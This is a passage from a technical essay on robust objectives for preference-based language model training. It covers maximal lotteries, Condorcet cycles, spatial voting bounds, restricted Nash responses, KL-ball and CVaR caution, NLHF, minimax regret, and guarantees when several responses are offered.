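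The guarantee also understates how well a policy does against weak opponents. Suppose the three-group example gains a fourth response that loses to each of A, B and C 90% of the time. The maximal lottery stays the same and wins 90% of its comparisons against the new response. Its guarantee is still one half, because it wins only half of its comparisons against the responses it uses itself.

### When several policies share the guarantee

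The objective depends only on the lowest win rate, so it can rate two policies as equal when one is better. Suppose responses E and F tie with each other, E beats G 90% of the time, F beats G 55% of the time, and the opponents are E, F and G. Every mixture of E and F has a worst-case win rate of 50%. Always playing F is therefore a maximin policy, even though always playing E does just as well against E and F and much better against G.

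Choosing among the policies with the best guarantee requires a second criterion. One option is the highest average win rate, which selects E here. If every opponent has a positive weight in the average, this rule never selects a policy when another does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The weights are arbitrary, and duplicating an opponent changes them, but they only affect the choice among policies with the same guarantee.

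A KL penalty also breaks ties, but less sensibly. As the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the maximin policy closest to the reference policy. If the reference policy plays E, F and G equally often, the solution approaches an equal mixture of E and F. This mixture wins 72.5% of the time against G, although 90% is possible without lowering the worst-case win rate.

Exact ties between responses may be rare, but policies also tie when one opponent is so strong that nothing they do against it makes a difference. If that opponent wins 90% of the time against every response, no policy can guarantee a win rate above 0.10. Every policy that wins at least 10% of the time against each of the other opponents then has the same worst-case win rate, so the objective gives almost no guidance on which policy to choose.

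### What happens without randomization

The limit of one half holds only if the policy can randomize among answers and the adversary can't see the chosen answer before replying. Otherwise, the Simpson–Kramer guarantee applies, which can fall towards zero as the number of alternatives grows.

The construction generalizes the familiar three-way cycle. Take m alternatives and m equally large groups of annotators. The first group ranks them 1, 2, 3, …, m. The second group starts at 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and puts 1 and 2 last, and so on. Alternative 1 is ahead of alternative 2 in every group except the one that starts at 2. So 1 beats 2 with a share of 1 − 1/m, and likewise each alternative beats the next, with m beating 1. MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, uses this construction to show that no supermajority requirement short of unanimity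 rules out cycles in general. (The post describes every candidate as beating every other by this margin, which is impossible. The margin applies only to the next candidate in the cycle.)

Every alternative therefore has an opponent against which it wins only 1/m of the time:

| Alternatives in the cycle | Best guarantee with one fixed response | Best guarantee with randomization |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
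| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The last column comes from playing all the alternatives equally often, which wins exactly half the time against each of them.

If every annotator has a consistent ranking without ties, 1/m is also the lowest possible value. The shares of annotators who rank each alternative first add up to one, so some alternative has a share of at least 1/m, and those annotators prefer it to anything else. This bound doesn't hold for a judge with inconsistent preferences. If a language model acting as judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, every fixed response has a worst-case win rate of zero, even with only three alternatives.

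### The 64% majority result

A cycle through 100 alternatives requires voters to disagree in a very particular pattern. Economists have looked for realistic conditions under which one alternative cannot lose badly. They usually place voters and alternatives in a space where each dimension is an issue, and assume that each voter prefers whichever alternative is closer to their ideal point. If the alternatives are a language model's responses, the dimensions might be length, formality and technical detail.

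In one dimension, the median voter's ideal point beats or ties with every alternative, but the worst case is much worse in more dimensions. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes a two-dimensional example due to Greenberg (1979), with three voters at the corners of a triangle. An alternative outside the triangle loses unanimously to the nearest point inside it. An alternative inside the triangle loses by two to one to the nearest point on one of the sides, because that point is closer to both voters at the ends of that side. With n dimensions and n + 1 voters, the same argument shows that every alternative can lose by n to 1, which leaves a guarantee of 1/(n + 1). Greenberg also proved that some alternative always guarantees at least this share when voters have continuous and convex preferences and the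 set of alternatives is compact and convex.

The example depends on all voters being at the corners. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions on how voters are spread under which no alternative can beat the mean voter's favourite under a 64% majority rule, in any number of dimensions. The theorem generalizes their 1988 result. If raters are spread this way, a policy that always gives the mean rater's favourite response wins at least 36% of the time against any opponent, including one that sees the response first.

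The geometry is easiest to follow when raters' ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region, one without holes or dents:

1. Let the policy's response be at the mean of the ideal points, and let the opponent choose any other response.
2. The points equally far from the two responses form a flat boundary halfway between them. Raters on the opponent's side prefer the opponent's response.
3. The mean lies on the policy's side of the boundary. If the boundary slid back until it passed through the mean, the policy could only lose raters.
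4. A theorem by Grünbaum, which *Grünbaum's inequality for sections* (2017) extends, gives a lower limit for the part of a convex region on either side of a flat cut through its mean. In n dimensions, that part is at least (n/(n + 1))ⁿ of the whole.

This lower limit falls as the number of dimensions grows, but it never drops below 1/e, or about 0.368. The opponent's share is therefore at most about 0.632, which is where the 64% comes from.

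| Dimensions | Greenberg's worst case, 1/(n + 1) | Raters spread evenly over a convex region, (n/(n + 1))ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.422 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.386 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.370 |

Caplin and Nalebuff's conditions allow much more than an even spread. As Crès and Ünver summarize them, the ideal points come from a σ-concave distribution with compact and convex support, which means roughly that the density of raters has one hump and no separate clusters. Polarized raters violate these conditions. If half want a blunt refusal and half want detailed help, the mean position may be a half-hearted answer that nobody likes. The three groups of annotators in the running example are separate clusters, so the theorem does not apply to them, although A's guarantee of 0.40 happens to exceed the bound.

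The result also requires the mean rater's favourite response to exist. A medium-length summary is possible, but no answer lies halfway between two incompatible diagnoses. The result is good reason to think that a fixed response will not lose very badly when responses differ mainly by degree and raters vary smoothly, but it is weak evidence of this when prompts divide people into camps.

Crès and Ünver are more optimistic for a different reason. They argue that a few ideological dimensions tie political candidates' positions on different issues together. If platforms vary along only a few dimensions, oriented at random among the n issues, then as n grows Greenberg's worst case almost surely turns into a nearly symmetric arrangement, and the mean voter's position becomes unbeatable under simple majority rule. Language models may also vary along a few main dimensions of style. However, the argument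 limits the challenger to those dimensions too, and an adversary looking for a weakness in a particular answer has no reason to stay within them.

### Opponents with responses the policy cannot give

Even a policy that randomizes can have a guarantee below one half if its opponents can give responses that raters prefer and it cannot. For example, a small model may face answers by experts or a larger model, or a developer may forbid responses that raters like, such as flattery. The policy cannot copy its opponents in these cases, so step 2 of the proof that the guarantee is at least one half fails.

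Suppose the policy in the three-group example cannot give response A, but its opponents can give all three responses. Its best choice is to give B 70% of the time and C 30%, which wins 42.5% of comparisons against each of A and B. This is one minus the 0.575 in the earlier table, because restricting the policy to B and C creates the same game as restricting the opponents to B and C, with the players' roles swapped. So if a policy can give only the responses in a set S, and its opponents can give any response, the highest win rate it can guarantee is 1 − v(S).

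A soft restriction has a smaller effect. If the policy can give A up to 10% of the time, the guaranteed win rate is 0.44, and it reaches 0.50 only when the policy can give A half the time. A KL penalty has a similar effect when the reference policy rarely produces a response that the maximal lottery includes. The trained policy can then win less than half the time against an opponent that is not subject to the penalty.

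A very strong opponent can also distort the policy. Suppose the set also includes an opponent that always gives a response D, which the policy cannot give and which beats A 88%, B 90% and C 85% of the time. No policy can now guarantee a win rate above 15%. Always playing C achieves that guarantee, winning 15% of the time against D but only 25% against B. The maximal lottery over A, B and C wins 12.5% against D and 50% against each of the others. The objective therefore gives up 25 percentage points against B to gain 2.5 against D, and training against the whole set produces the same policy as training against D alone. Regret, which compares the policy's win rate against each opponent with the best achievable one, would make D matter much less, because the best reply to D does only slightly better against it than other policies do.

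### Opponents who change from prompt to prompt

So far, the adversary picks one opponent and keeps it for every prompt. An adversary who can choose again for each prompt is more dangerous. Suppose a policy has the following win rates against two opponents, X and Y, on two equally common prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against X | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Against Y | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
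| Against the worse of the two on each prompt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose a policy wins half the time against each of two opponents, X and Y, but only 30% of the time against an adversary who picks X for prompt 1 and Y for prompt 2. Letting the adversary choose an opponent for each prompt never raises the worst-case win rate, because the average of the lowest win rates on each prompt is never higher than the lowest average win rate against a single opponent. It is equivalent to adding every combination of the opponents across prompts to the set, and ten models on 500 prompts give 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations.

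A policy that can give any response can still guarantee a win rate of one half, because the earlier proof applies to each prompt separately. If X and Y tie with each other on both prompts, always copying X wins half the time against X, against Y, and against any adversary who switches between them. The policy in the table also guarantees 0.5 against each whole system, so the plain objective scores the two policies equally, even though the one in the table does far worse against an adversary who switches.

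Protecting against an opponent who switches between systems can lower the win rate against opponents who don't. Suppose there are two prompts, both with the preference matrix of the three-group example. X answers the first prompt with C and the second with B, and Y does the reverse. Always playing B wins 75% of the time on the prompt where the opponent answers C and 50% on the other, so it wins 62.5% against both X and Y. No policy has a better guarantee against these two systems. But always playing B wins only 50% against an adversary who switches between X and Y from prompt to prompt. The best policy against that adversary is an equal mixture of A and B on each prompt, which guarantees 57.5%. The mixture also wins 57.5% against X and against Y, five percentage points less than always playing B.

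The relevant adversary depends on what the developer is competing with. A rival model in an arena is usually a single system, so the prompts it handles badly offset the ones it handles well. A service that routes each prompt to the most suitable of several models is much more like the switching adversary, and so is a user who knows which of several assistants to ask about what. Nash learning from human feedback already covers switching, because its guarantee applies to each prompt separately.

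An evaluator who measures a guarantee prompt by prompt also needs many judgments per prompt. Suppose a policy wins half the time against each of five opponents on every prompt, and the evaluator collects one independent comparison with each opponent per prompt. The worst of the five results is a win only if the policy wins all five, which happens about 3% of the time, so the measured guarantee would be about 0.03 instead of 0.50. Grouping prompts into categories such as coding, medical questions and creative writing, and letting the adversary choose one opponent per category, greatly reduces this error. The guarantee then covers an opponent that is strongest in one category, but not one that targets individual prompts within it.

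## Can unlikely opponents be given less weight?

A developer who expects a particular opponent but isn't certain can use an objective that falls between the win rate against that opponent and the worst-case win rate. Each such objective has a parameter that controls how far the real opponent may differ from the expected one. This parameter has to be set carefully, because in the three-group example even settings that allow only a fairly small difference lead to the fully cautious policy.

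### An expected opponent and a chance of surprise

Let ν₀ be the expected opponent. The simplest compromise assumes that the policy meets ν₀ with probability 1 − ε and the worst possible opponent otherwise:

max over π of (1 − ε) · πᵀPν₀ + ε · min over ν of πᵀPν.

Statisticians call this *contamination*. At ε = 0 only the expected opponent matters, and at ε = 1 the objective is the plain worst case. ε is the probability of meeting an opponent that does as much damage as possible, so a developer who thinks there is a 30% chance of meeting an unfamiliar but not especially dangerous opponent should set ε below 0.3.

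Suppose the expected opponent always plays C. Always playing B then scores 0.75(1 − ε) + 0.35ε, or 0.75 − 0.40ε, and the maximal lottery scores 0.50 whatever ε is. B does better until ε reaches 0.625. Around that point, however, a third policy beats both:

| ε | Best policy | Win rate against C | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | always B | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 B, 0.3 C | 0.675 | 0.425 |
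| Above 0.7 | 0.5 A, 0.2 B, 0.3 C | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The switch happens at ε = 0.7 because the contaminated opponent can then imitate the maximal lottery. The opponent plays C at least 1 − ε of the time, and the maximal lottery plays C 30% of the time, so imitation becomes possible once 1 − ε falls to 0.3. No policy wins more than half the time against the maximal lottery.

The idea comes from poker research. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, call the solution a *restricted Nash response* and write p for 1 − ε. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the underlying game as a coin flip that selects one of two copies of the original game. The opponent has to follow the model in one copy and plays freely in the other, and only the opponent sees the coin. Any method that finds equilibria can therefore find restricted Nash responses.

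Johanson and colleagues also prove that a restricted response is the best reply to the expected opponent among all policies that are at least as safe. To prove this for win rates, let π maximize the objective for some ε below 1, and let π' have a guarantee at least as high. If π' also won more often against ν₀, it would score higher than π on the objective, which is impossible because π maximizes it.

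The same kind of comparison limits the damage if the expectation is wrong. The maximal lottery always scores at least 0.50, so the best policy does too, and it follows that

0.50 − guarantee ≤ ((1 − ε)/ε) · (win rate against ν₀ − 0.50).

At ε = 0.5, the policy's win rate can fall below one half by no more than the policy gains against the expected opponent. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested an approximate version that looks only a limited number of moves ahead, using a small poker game, Leduc Hold'em. At this setting, the worst-case loss rarely reached a tenth of the gain. The risk is larger relative to the gain in the three-response example, where the mixture of B and C gains 0.175 and risks 0.075.

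### What happened in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested restricted responses in two-player Texas Hold'em. They recorded the play of seven programs, built a model of each, and computed an ordinary best reply and a restricted response to each model. They chose p so that the restricted response could lose at most about 0.1 small bets per hand in the simplified game used for the computation. By comparison, a player who always folds loses 0.75 small bets per hand.

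The program A60 was very weak. The best reply to it won 2,170 per hand from A60 but lost 142 on average over all eight opponents in the test. The restricted response won 582 from A60 and averaged 78 over all eight, while a program close to equilibrium won 93 from A60 and averaged 56. But most of the restricted response's winnings came from A60. Against the other seven opponents it averaged about 7, compared with 51 for the near-equilibrium program, so its protection against a wrong model did not make it a good all-round player.

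A further test used two independently written poker programs for which nobody had built a response. An adaptive player that chose among four restricted responses during each match won more against them than the equilibrium program did. It did poorly when given ordinary best replies instead. This is encouraging for developers who know last year's competitors and expect this year's to share some of their weaknesses, although two programs are a small sample.

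### Opponents close to the expected one

Contamination lets the surprise opponent be anyone. Another approach limits the distance between the real opponent and the expected one. With a limit of ρ on the KL divergence, the objective is

max over π of min over ν with KL(ν ‖ ν₀) ≤ ρ of πᵀPν.

The permitted opponents form a *KL ball* of radius ρ around ν₀. At ρ = 0 the ball contains only ν₀, and a larger radius permits more opponents.

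Finding the worst opponent in the ball looks difficult when there are many responses, but the problem reduces to choosing one number. Write w(y') for the policy's win rate against the response y'. Now replace the limit with a charge of τ per unit of divergence:

1. The opponent minimizes Σ ν(y')w(y') + τ · KL(ν ‖ ν₀).
2. Define Z = Σ ν₀(y') exp(−w(y')/τ) and ν\*(y') = ν₀(y') exp(−w(y')/τ)/Z.
3. Substituting these definitions turns the quantity in step 1 into τ · KL(ν ‖ ν\*) − τ log Z.
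4. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The opponent therefore plays ν\*, and the minimum is −τ log Z.

The worst opponent starts from the expected one and shifts probability towards responses that the policy rarely beats. For a fixed radius, we choose the charge that gives the highest value after subtracting τρ:

min over the ball of Σ ν(y')w(y') = max over τ > 0 of [−τ log Σ ν₀(y') exp(−w(y')/τ) − τρ].

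This is the *dual* form. Its right-hand side needs only an average over the expected opponent's responses, which a developer can estimate by sampling.

Suppose the expected opponent plays A, B and C equally often. Among single responses, B is best until the radius ρ reaches about 0.0375, after which A is best. At that radius, the worst opponent for B is still fairly ordinary, playing A 44% of the time, B 34% and C 22%. A and B each have a worst-case win rate of about 0.489 there, while an equal mixture of the two has 0.505.

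A KL ball excludes any opponent that sometimes plays something the expected opponent never plays. If the expected opponent always plays C, then KL(ν ‖ ν₀) is infinite for every other opponent, so the ball contains only C, whatever its radius. Reversing the order of the two distributions fixes this, because KL(ν₀ ‖ ν) is −log ν(C), and limiting it to ρ makes the opponent play C at least a fraction e^(−ρ) of the time. This is exactly the contamination set with ε = 1 − e^(−ρ). The usual direction suits a developer who knows the range of likely answers but not their frequencies, while contamination is better if a competitor may do something new.

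### The worst fraction of opponents

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average win rate over the worst fraction α of opponents. With ten equally likely models and α = 0.3, it is the average over the three models against which the policy does worst. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it becomes the lowest win rate against anything the expected opponent ever plays. Horwitz and colleagues use a standard formula that avoids sorting the opponents:

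CVaR_α(w) = max over η of [η − (1/α) · E max(η − w, 0)].

The best η is the win rate at the edge of the worst fraction. Equivalently, CVaR is the win rate against the worst opponent that plays each response at most 1/α times as often as expected.

For an expected opponent that plays A, B and C equally often, the values are:

| Policy | α = 1 | α = 0.83 | α = 0.67 | α = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
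| Always A | 0.517 | 0.490 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| Always B | 0.533 | 0.490 | 0.425 | 0.350 |
| A and B equally | 0.525 | 0.515 | 0.500 | 0.425 |
| Maximal lottery | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The better single response changes from B to A when α falls below about 0.83. Ignoring the best sixth of the comparisons is enough to cause this change because B's high average comes from its win rate of 0.75 against C.

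If the policy can randomize, α = 0.67 is already as cautious as the full worst case. The opponent may then play any response up to half the time, which is just enough to play the maximal lottery. The same thing happens with every set of permitted opponents once it contains a maximal lottery. In this example, the maximal lottery is the only best policy beyond the following points:

| Permitted opponents | Fully cautious beyond |
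|---|---|
| Contamination, expecting C | ε = 0.7 |
| Contamination, expecting A, B and C equally | ε = 0.4 |
| KL ball, expecting A, B and C equally | ρ = 0.069 |
| CVaR, expecting A, B and C equally | α = 0.67 (smaller is more cautious) |

Setting a parameter halfway along its scale may therefore not produce a compromise. If ν₀ is uniform over a list of models, duplicates in the list can also change these objectives, just as they can change a plain average.

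### What the KL penalty does in Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) already contains a soft limit on the opponent. Its full objective is

max over π of min over ν of πᵀPν − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(ν ‖ π_ref).

The second penalty makes it costly for the opponent to move away from the reference policy, and the four steps above apply to it with π_ref in place of ν₀. Eliminating the opponent leaves

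max over π of −τ log E exp(−w(y')/τ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y' comes from the reference policy and w(y') is the win rate of π against y'. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, obtain the same expression as a step towards a method for uncertain preferences.

The logarithmic term is a soft minimum like the Leader's score in Stackelberg learning, but it applies to the whole policy instead of a single response. If the reference policy plays A, B and C equally often, the soft minimum for always playing A is 0.511 at τ = 1, close to the average win rate of 0.517. It falls to 0.448 at τ = 0.05 and approaches the lowest win rate, 0.40, as τ approaches 0. The NLHF objective is therefore somewhere between beating the reference policy and beating every opponent.

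The trained policies show this too. With the same reference policy and τ = 0.1:

| Objective | A | B | C | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the reference policy, with KL penalty | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.453 |
| NLHF, with KL penalty | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.475 |
| Beat everyone, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.500 |

How much a dangerous response matters depends on how often the reference policy gives it. Suppose a policy wins half the time against almost every response, but only 10% of the time against a type that the reference policy gives once in a thousand attempts. At τ = 0.2 the soft minimum is 0.499, almost the same as if the dangerous type didn't exist. At τ = 0.05 it is 0.431, still far above the true worst case of 0.10. A competitor built on a different base model may give such responses all the time, so NLHF with a moderate penalty offers little protection against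 it.

NLHF also uses a single weight, τ, to keep both the opponent and the trained policy close to the reference policy, so lowering τ lets both move further away. A developer who wants to let the opponent move further while keeping the trained policy close needs two separate weights. The two policies then generally differ in equilibrium, so training has to keep track of both.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead write NLHF with a hard limit that keeps both the policy and the opponent within the same KL ball around the reference policy. They show that the two forms are equivalent. The hard limit makes the guarantee easier to state. The solution wins at least half the time against every policy in the ball, because the policy can copy any permitted opponent.

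*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) allows a general convex penalty in place of the usual KL divergence and proves that the game still has a unique equilibrium under its conditions. For example, if the penalty on the opponent is a KL divergence in the opposite direction, τ · KL(π_ref ‖ ν), the opponent plays each response of the reference policy with probability τ · π_ref(y')/(w(y') − c), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight on a dangerous response then grows in inverse proportion to w(y') − c instead of exponentially.

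### Risk-sensitive preference games

Horwitz and colleagues proposed a different way to add caution to NLHF in May 2026. In their *risk-sensitive preference games*, each response gets a cautious score instead of its average win rate against the opponent:

(P_R ν)(y) = R[P(y beats y')], with y' drawn from ν.

Horwitz and colleagues call P_R the *risk-adjusted preference operator*. R is a *risk measure*, a rule that turns a range of possible win rates into one number. If R is the average, the game is ordinary NLHF. The main alternatives are CVaR and the *entropic* measure, which is the soft minimum from the previous section. Their parameter for the entropic measure is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value of theirs means more caution.

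In equilibrium, the policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp((P_R π)(y)/τ). The policy is on both sides of this equation because it serves as its own opponent. Training a policy against itself, or *self-play*, is attractive because the developer needs only one large model, but in NLHF it relies on one side's win rate being one minus the other's. A cautious objective such as CVaR doesn't preserve this relationship. If a policy is certain to beat half of its opponent's responses and certain to lose to the rest, its CVaR at α = 0.5 is zero. The opponent's CVaR may also be zero, in which case the two values add up to 0 instead of 1.

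Self-play survives because these risk measures have *translation invariance*: adding a constant to every possible win rate adds the same constant to the score. The argument is as follows:

1. The opponent wants to minimize the policy's win rate, so its payoff for a response a is −P(y beats a), which equals P(a beats y) − 1.
2. By translation invariance, its cautious score for a is R[P(a beats y)] − 1.
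3. This is the score the policy would give to a, minus 1. Subtracting 1 from every score does not change which responses are better or by how much.
4. Both sides therefore follow the same rule. If there is only one equilibrium, both sides must play the same policy in it.

Step 4 needs a unique equilibrium. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique when the penalty is strong enough relative to the caution, specifically when τ > 2λ. To define λ, let J be the matrix of how each response's score changes when the opponent's probabilities change. Then λ is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 over all policies and over changes in probability that sum to zero. Without caution, J equals P, λ is zero, and any positive penalty is enough. With strong caution, λ can exceed τ/2, and training may cycle.

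For the entropic measure, λ is small when the caution is slight. Horwitz and colleagues claim the same for CVaR, with a bound on λ that shrinks to zero as α approaches 1. That bound fails in the three-group example. If the opponent plays B almost always, CVaR at α = 0.99 gives no weight to a response that the opponent gives less than 1% of the time and that B beats easily. This makes λ at least 0.05 for every α below 1, while the bound at α = 0.99 is below 0.002. So when τ is 0.1 or less, the theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium in this example, however close α is to 1. Training may still work, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

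### Caution about each response

The risk-adjusted operator scores each response separately, which is more cautious than measuring the risk of the whole policy. A mixture of responses can be safe even if none of them is safe alone, because one response can do well against opponents that another does badly against. Separate scores don't account for this, because each response is scored against its own worst opponents.

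At α = 0.67, against an opponent that plays A, B and C equally often, the CVaR scores of A, B and C are 0.450, 0.425 and 0.375. The maximal lottery has a win rate of 0.50 against each response the opponent might give, so the CVaR of the policy as a whole is 0.50. Its average score is only 0.4225, however, which makes it look worse than always playing A.

In the extreme case, R is the lowest win rate against any response the opponent can give. The KL penalty keeps every response possible, so the scores are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. As the penalty shrinks, the policy almost always plays A, the Simpson–Kramer choice. Ordinary NLHF approaches the maximal lottery in the same limit, so adding caution lowers the guarantee from 0.50 to 0.40. This much caution is appropriate only against an adversary who sees each answer before replying.

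The equilibrium also has no general guarantee against hostile opponents. Both players in the game are cautious about their own results, and neither tries to minimize the other's cautious score.

Horwitz and colleagues motivate their approach partly with responses that some people love and others hate, but a risk measure over opponents can't identify these responses. If half the raters prefer a response to everything else and the other half prefer everything else to it, its win rate is 0.50 against every opponent, so every such measure gives it 0.50. Their method can also apply the risk measure to groups of raters, which does address the problem, or to prompts. Applying it to prompts only makes training concentrate on the difficult ones and leaves the equilibrium on each prompt unchanged.

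### Minimizing regret instead

The objectives so far all compare win rates, so an opponent matters most when the policy does badly against it, even if every other policy would do just as badly. *Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares the policy with the best reply to each opponent:

min over π of max over ν of [max over π' of π'ᵀPν − πᵀPν].

The quantity in brackets is the regret from the previous section. It is largest against one of the pure opponents, so checking A, B and C is enough in the example.

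| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery: win rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Maximal lottery: regret | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 A, 0.5 B, 0.2 C: win rate | 0.445 | 0.495 | 0.595 | |
| 0.3 A, 0.5 B, 0.2 C: regret | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.155 |

The minimax-regret policy plays B more often because there is most to win against opponent C. This reduces the largest regret from 0.25 to 0.155 but lowers the guaranteed win rate from 0.50 to 0.445.

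Minimizing the maximum regret works well when the set includes an opponent that nobody can beat, such as the very strong response D from the previous section. Adding D changed the policy with the best worst-case win rate to always playing C. It doesn't change the minimax-regret policy, because that policy's regret against D is only 0.034.

Regret's weakness is that it depends on responses the policy never uses. Suppose the policy can also give a response E, which wins 85% of the time against C but only 10% against A and B, while the opponents still play only A, B and C. The best reply to C now wins 85% instead of 75%, so every policy's regret against C rises by 0.10. The minimax-regret policy becomes 0.1 A, 0.7 B and 0.2 C, with no probability on E, and its guarantee falls to 0.415. The maximin policy does not change.

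Minimizing the largest regret is difficult in practice for language models, because the developer has to know the best achievable win rate against every opponent. Estimating these win rates may take a separate training run for each opponent, and an estimate can be too high if a response exploits a flaw in the judge. If the best achievable win rate is the same against every opponent, minimizing the largest regret is the same as maximizing the worst-case win rate, so estimating the win rates brings no benefit.

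### Choosing how much caution to use

Horwitz and colleagues treat the choice of risk measure as a modelling question and leave it open. A developer can use data to settle part of it. For uncertain preference matrices, Ahmed and colleagues suggest choosing a radius large enough to include every matrix that is statistically plausible given the comparisons. A developer can choose the radius for opponents in the same way. If 100 observed answers from competitors were split evenly between A, B and C, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% confidence region with a KL radius of about 0.030. With 43 answers, the radius is about 0.07, which is large enough to make the objective in the example fully cautious.

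This calculation covers only sampling error and assumes that future opponents will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when competitors keep releasing new models. A developer with records from several periods can measure how far the mix of answers moved from one period to the next and use a radius of that size. The developer should first group the answers into broad types, such as short and long or cautious and direct, because the KL divergence between two models' full texts adds up word by word and can be very large for long answers even when readers would notice little difference.

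Johanson and colleagues instead started from the loss they were willing to risk and adjusted p to match. This is easier to defend to someone outside the field, who will understand "we accept a worst-case win rate of 40%" more readily than "we chose ε = 0.5". In the example, the best policy with a worst-case win rate of at least 40% plays B 80% of the time and C 20%, and it wins 70% of comparisons against C. No value of ε selects this policy alone. At ε = 0.5 it ties with always playing B and with playing B 70% of the time and C 30%, so it is simpler to set the minimum win rate directly.

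The amount of caution can also vary with the evidence. Johanson and Bowling, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, trust their model of the opponent more in situations where they have seen the opponent act more often. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), the agent moves from equilibrium towards the best reply during play as confidence in the model grows. A developer with thousands of recorded comparisons on coding prompts and a few dozen on legal ones could likewise use a small ε for coding and a larger one for law.

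For NLHF, theory gives little reason to prefer one radius to another. Gölz and colleagues compare average user satisfaction under NLHF with the highest average that any policy in the same KL ball could achieve. In their model, each user has individual Bradley–Terry preferences, and a parameter β sets how reliably users choose the response they like better. When β is large, the best policy achieves about β/2 times the average satisfaction of NLHF in the worst case, whatever the radius.

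The exact value often has little effect on the policy. In the contamination example, every ε between 0.5 and 0.7 gives the same policy, so two people who disagree about whether the risk is 0.55 or 0.65 would still choose the same one. A developer can train at several values and report, for each, the win rate against the expected opponent and the guaranteed win rate. If plausible values lead to very different policies, the developer must make a judgment about future opponents that the comparison data cannot settle.

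## Can a policy guarantee more than half?

If any policy can be the opponent, a policy that gives one response can't guarantee a win rate above one half, because it may face a copy of itself. A policy that offers the user several responses can do better if the user picks the best of them and the opponent offers only one. With k responses, the highest guarantee possible in general is k/(k+1), which is two thirds for two responses and 90% for nine.

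### Offering k responses

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) assumes that each user ranks all the responses and judges a set by its best member. A policy offers k responses against an opponent's one, and wins if a random user finds at least one of the k at least as good as the opponent's. The policy is *(k, f(k))-robustly aligned* if it wins with probability at least f(k) on every prompt against every such opponent. A response identical to the opponent's therefore counts as a full win, whereas the preference matrix counts it as half a win.

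A family of policies, one for each k, achieves *asymptotic universal alignment* if f(k) approaches 1 as k grows. This is a weak requirement, since even a policy that picks responses uniformly at random meets it. But with a million possible responses, that policy would need something like a million draws to bring f(k) close to 1, so the speed at which f(k) rises is what matters.

The definition protects minorities. If more than 1 − f(k) of users share a favourite response, the policy must sometimes give it, or an opponent that always gives it would push the policy's win rate below f(k). For example, a policy that guarantees 0.80 with four responses must sometimes give any response that more than a fifth of users like best.

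### Why k/(k+1) is achievable

Cai and Zheng's proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits one response to the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random user strictly prefers that player's response to all the others.

1. The game has a *symmetric equilibrium*, in which every player uses the same policy π\* and no player gains by switching to another. This follows from standard results, because the players are interchangeable and each payoff is linear in the player's own policy.
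2. When all k + 1 players use π\*, at most one response can be strictly better than all the others. Each player has the same chance of submitting it, so each payoff is at most 1/(k+1).
3. A lone deviator facing k copies of π\* does no better than another copy would. So no opponent has more than a 1/(k+1) chance of beating all k responses.
4. Drawing k responses independently from π\* therefore wins with probability at least k/(k+1).

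No method can do better in general. Suppose there are m possible responses and users' rankings are completely random. A response the policy has not offered is better than all k offered ones with probability 1/(k+1). The policy offers only k of the m responses at a time, so it must offer at least one of them no more than k/m of the time. An opponent that always gives that response limits the policy's win rate to at most k/(k+1) · (1 + 1/m), which approaches k/(k+1) as m grows.

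The result has a history in voting theory. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced *stable lotteries*, which are random choices of a whole committee. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) had already proved that k independent draws from one distribution are enough to guarantee k/(k+1). For k = 1, these distributions are the maximal lotteries. Independent draws matter for language models because a developer can train an ordinary policy and sample it k times. A policy over whole sets would have to choose among as many as mᵏ combinations.

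Independence can cost something on a particular prompt. In the example with three groups of annotators, the guarantees with two responses are:

| Two responses offered | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Always A and B | 0.75 |
| Two draws from the maximal lottery (0.5 A, 0.2 B, 0.3 C) | 0.74 |
| Two draws from 0.38 A, 0.34 B, 0.28 C | 0.82 |
| A and B 43% of the time, A and C 30%, B and C 27% | 0.89 |

The last policy does best because it never draws a duplicate. Independent draws can also do worse for reasons other than duplicates. Charikar and colleagues describe a long cycle of alternatives in which a random pair from opposite sides of the cycle wins about 3/4 of the time, while two independent draws can guarantee only 2/3.

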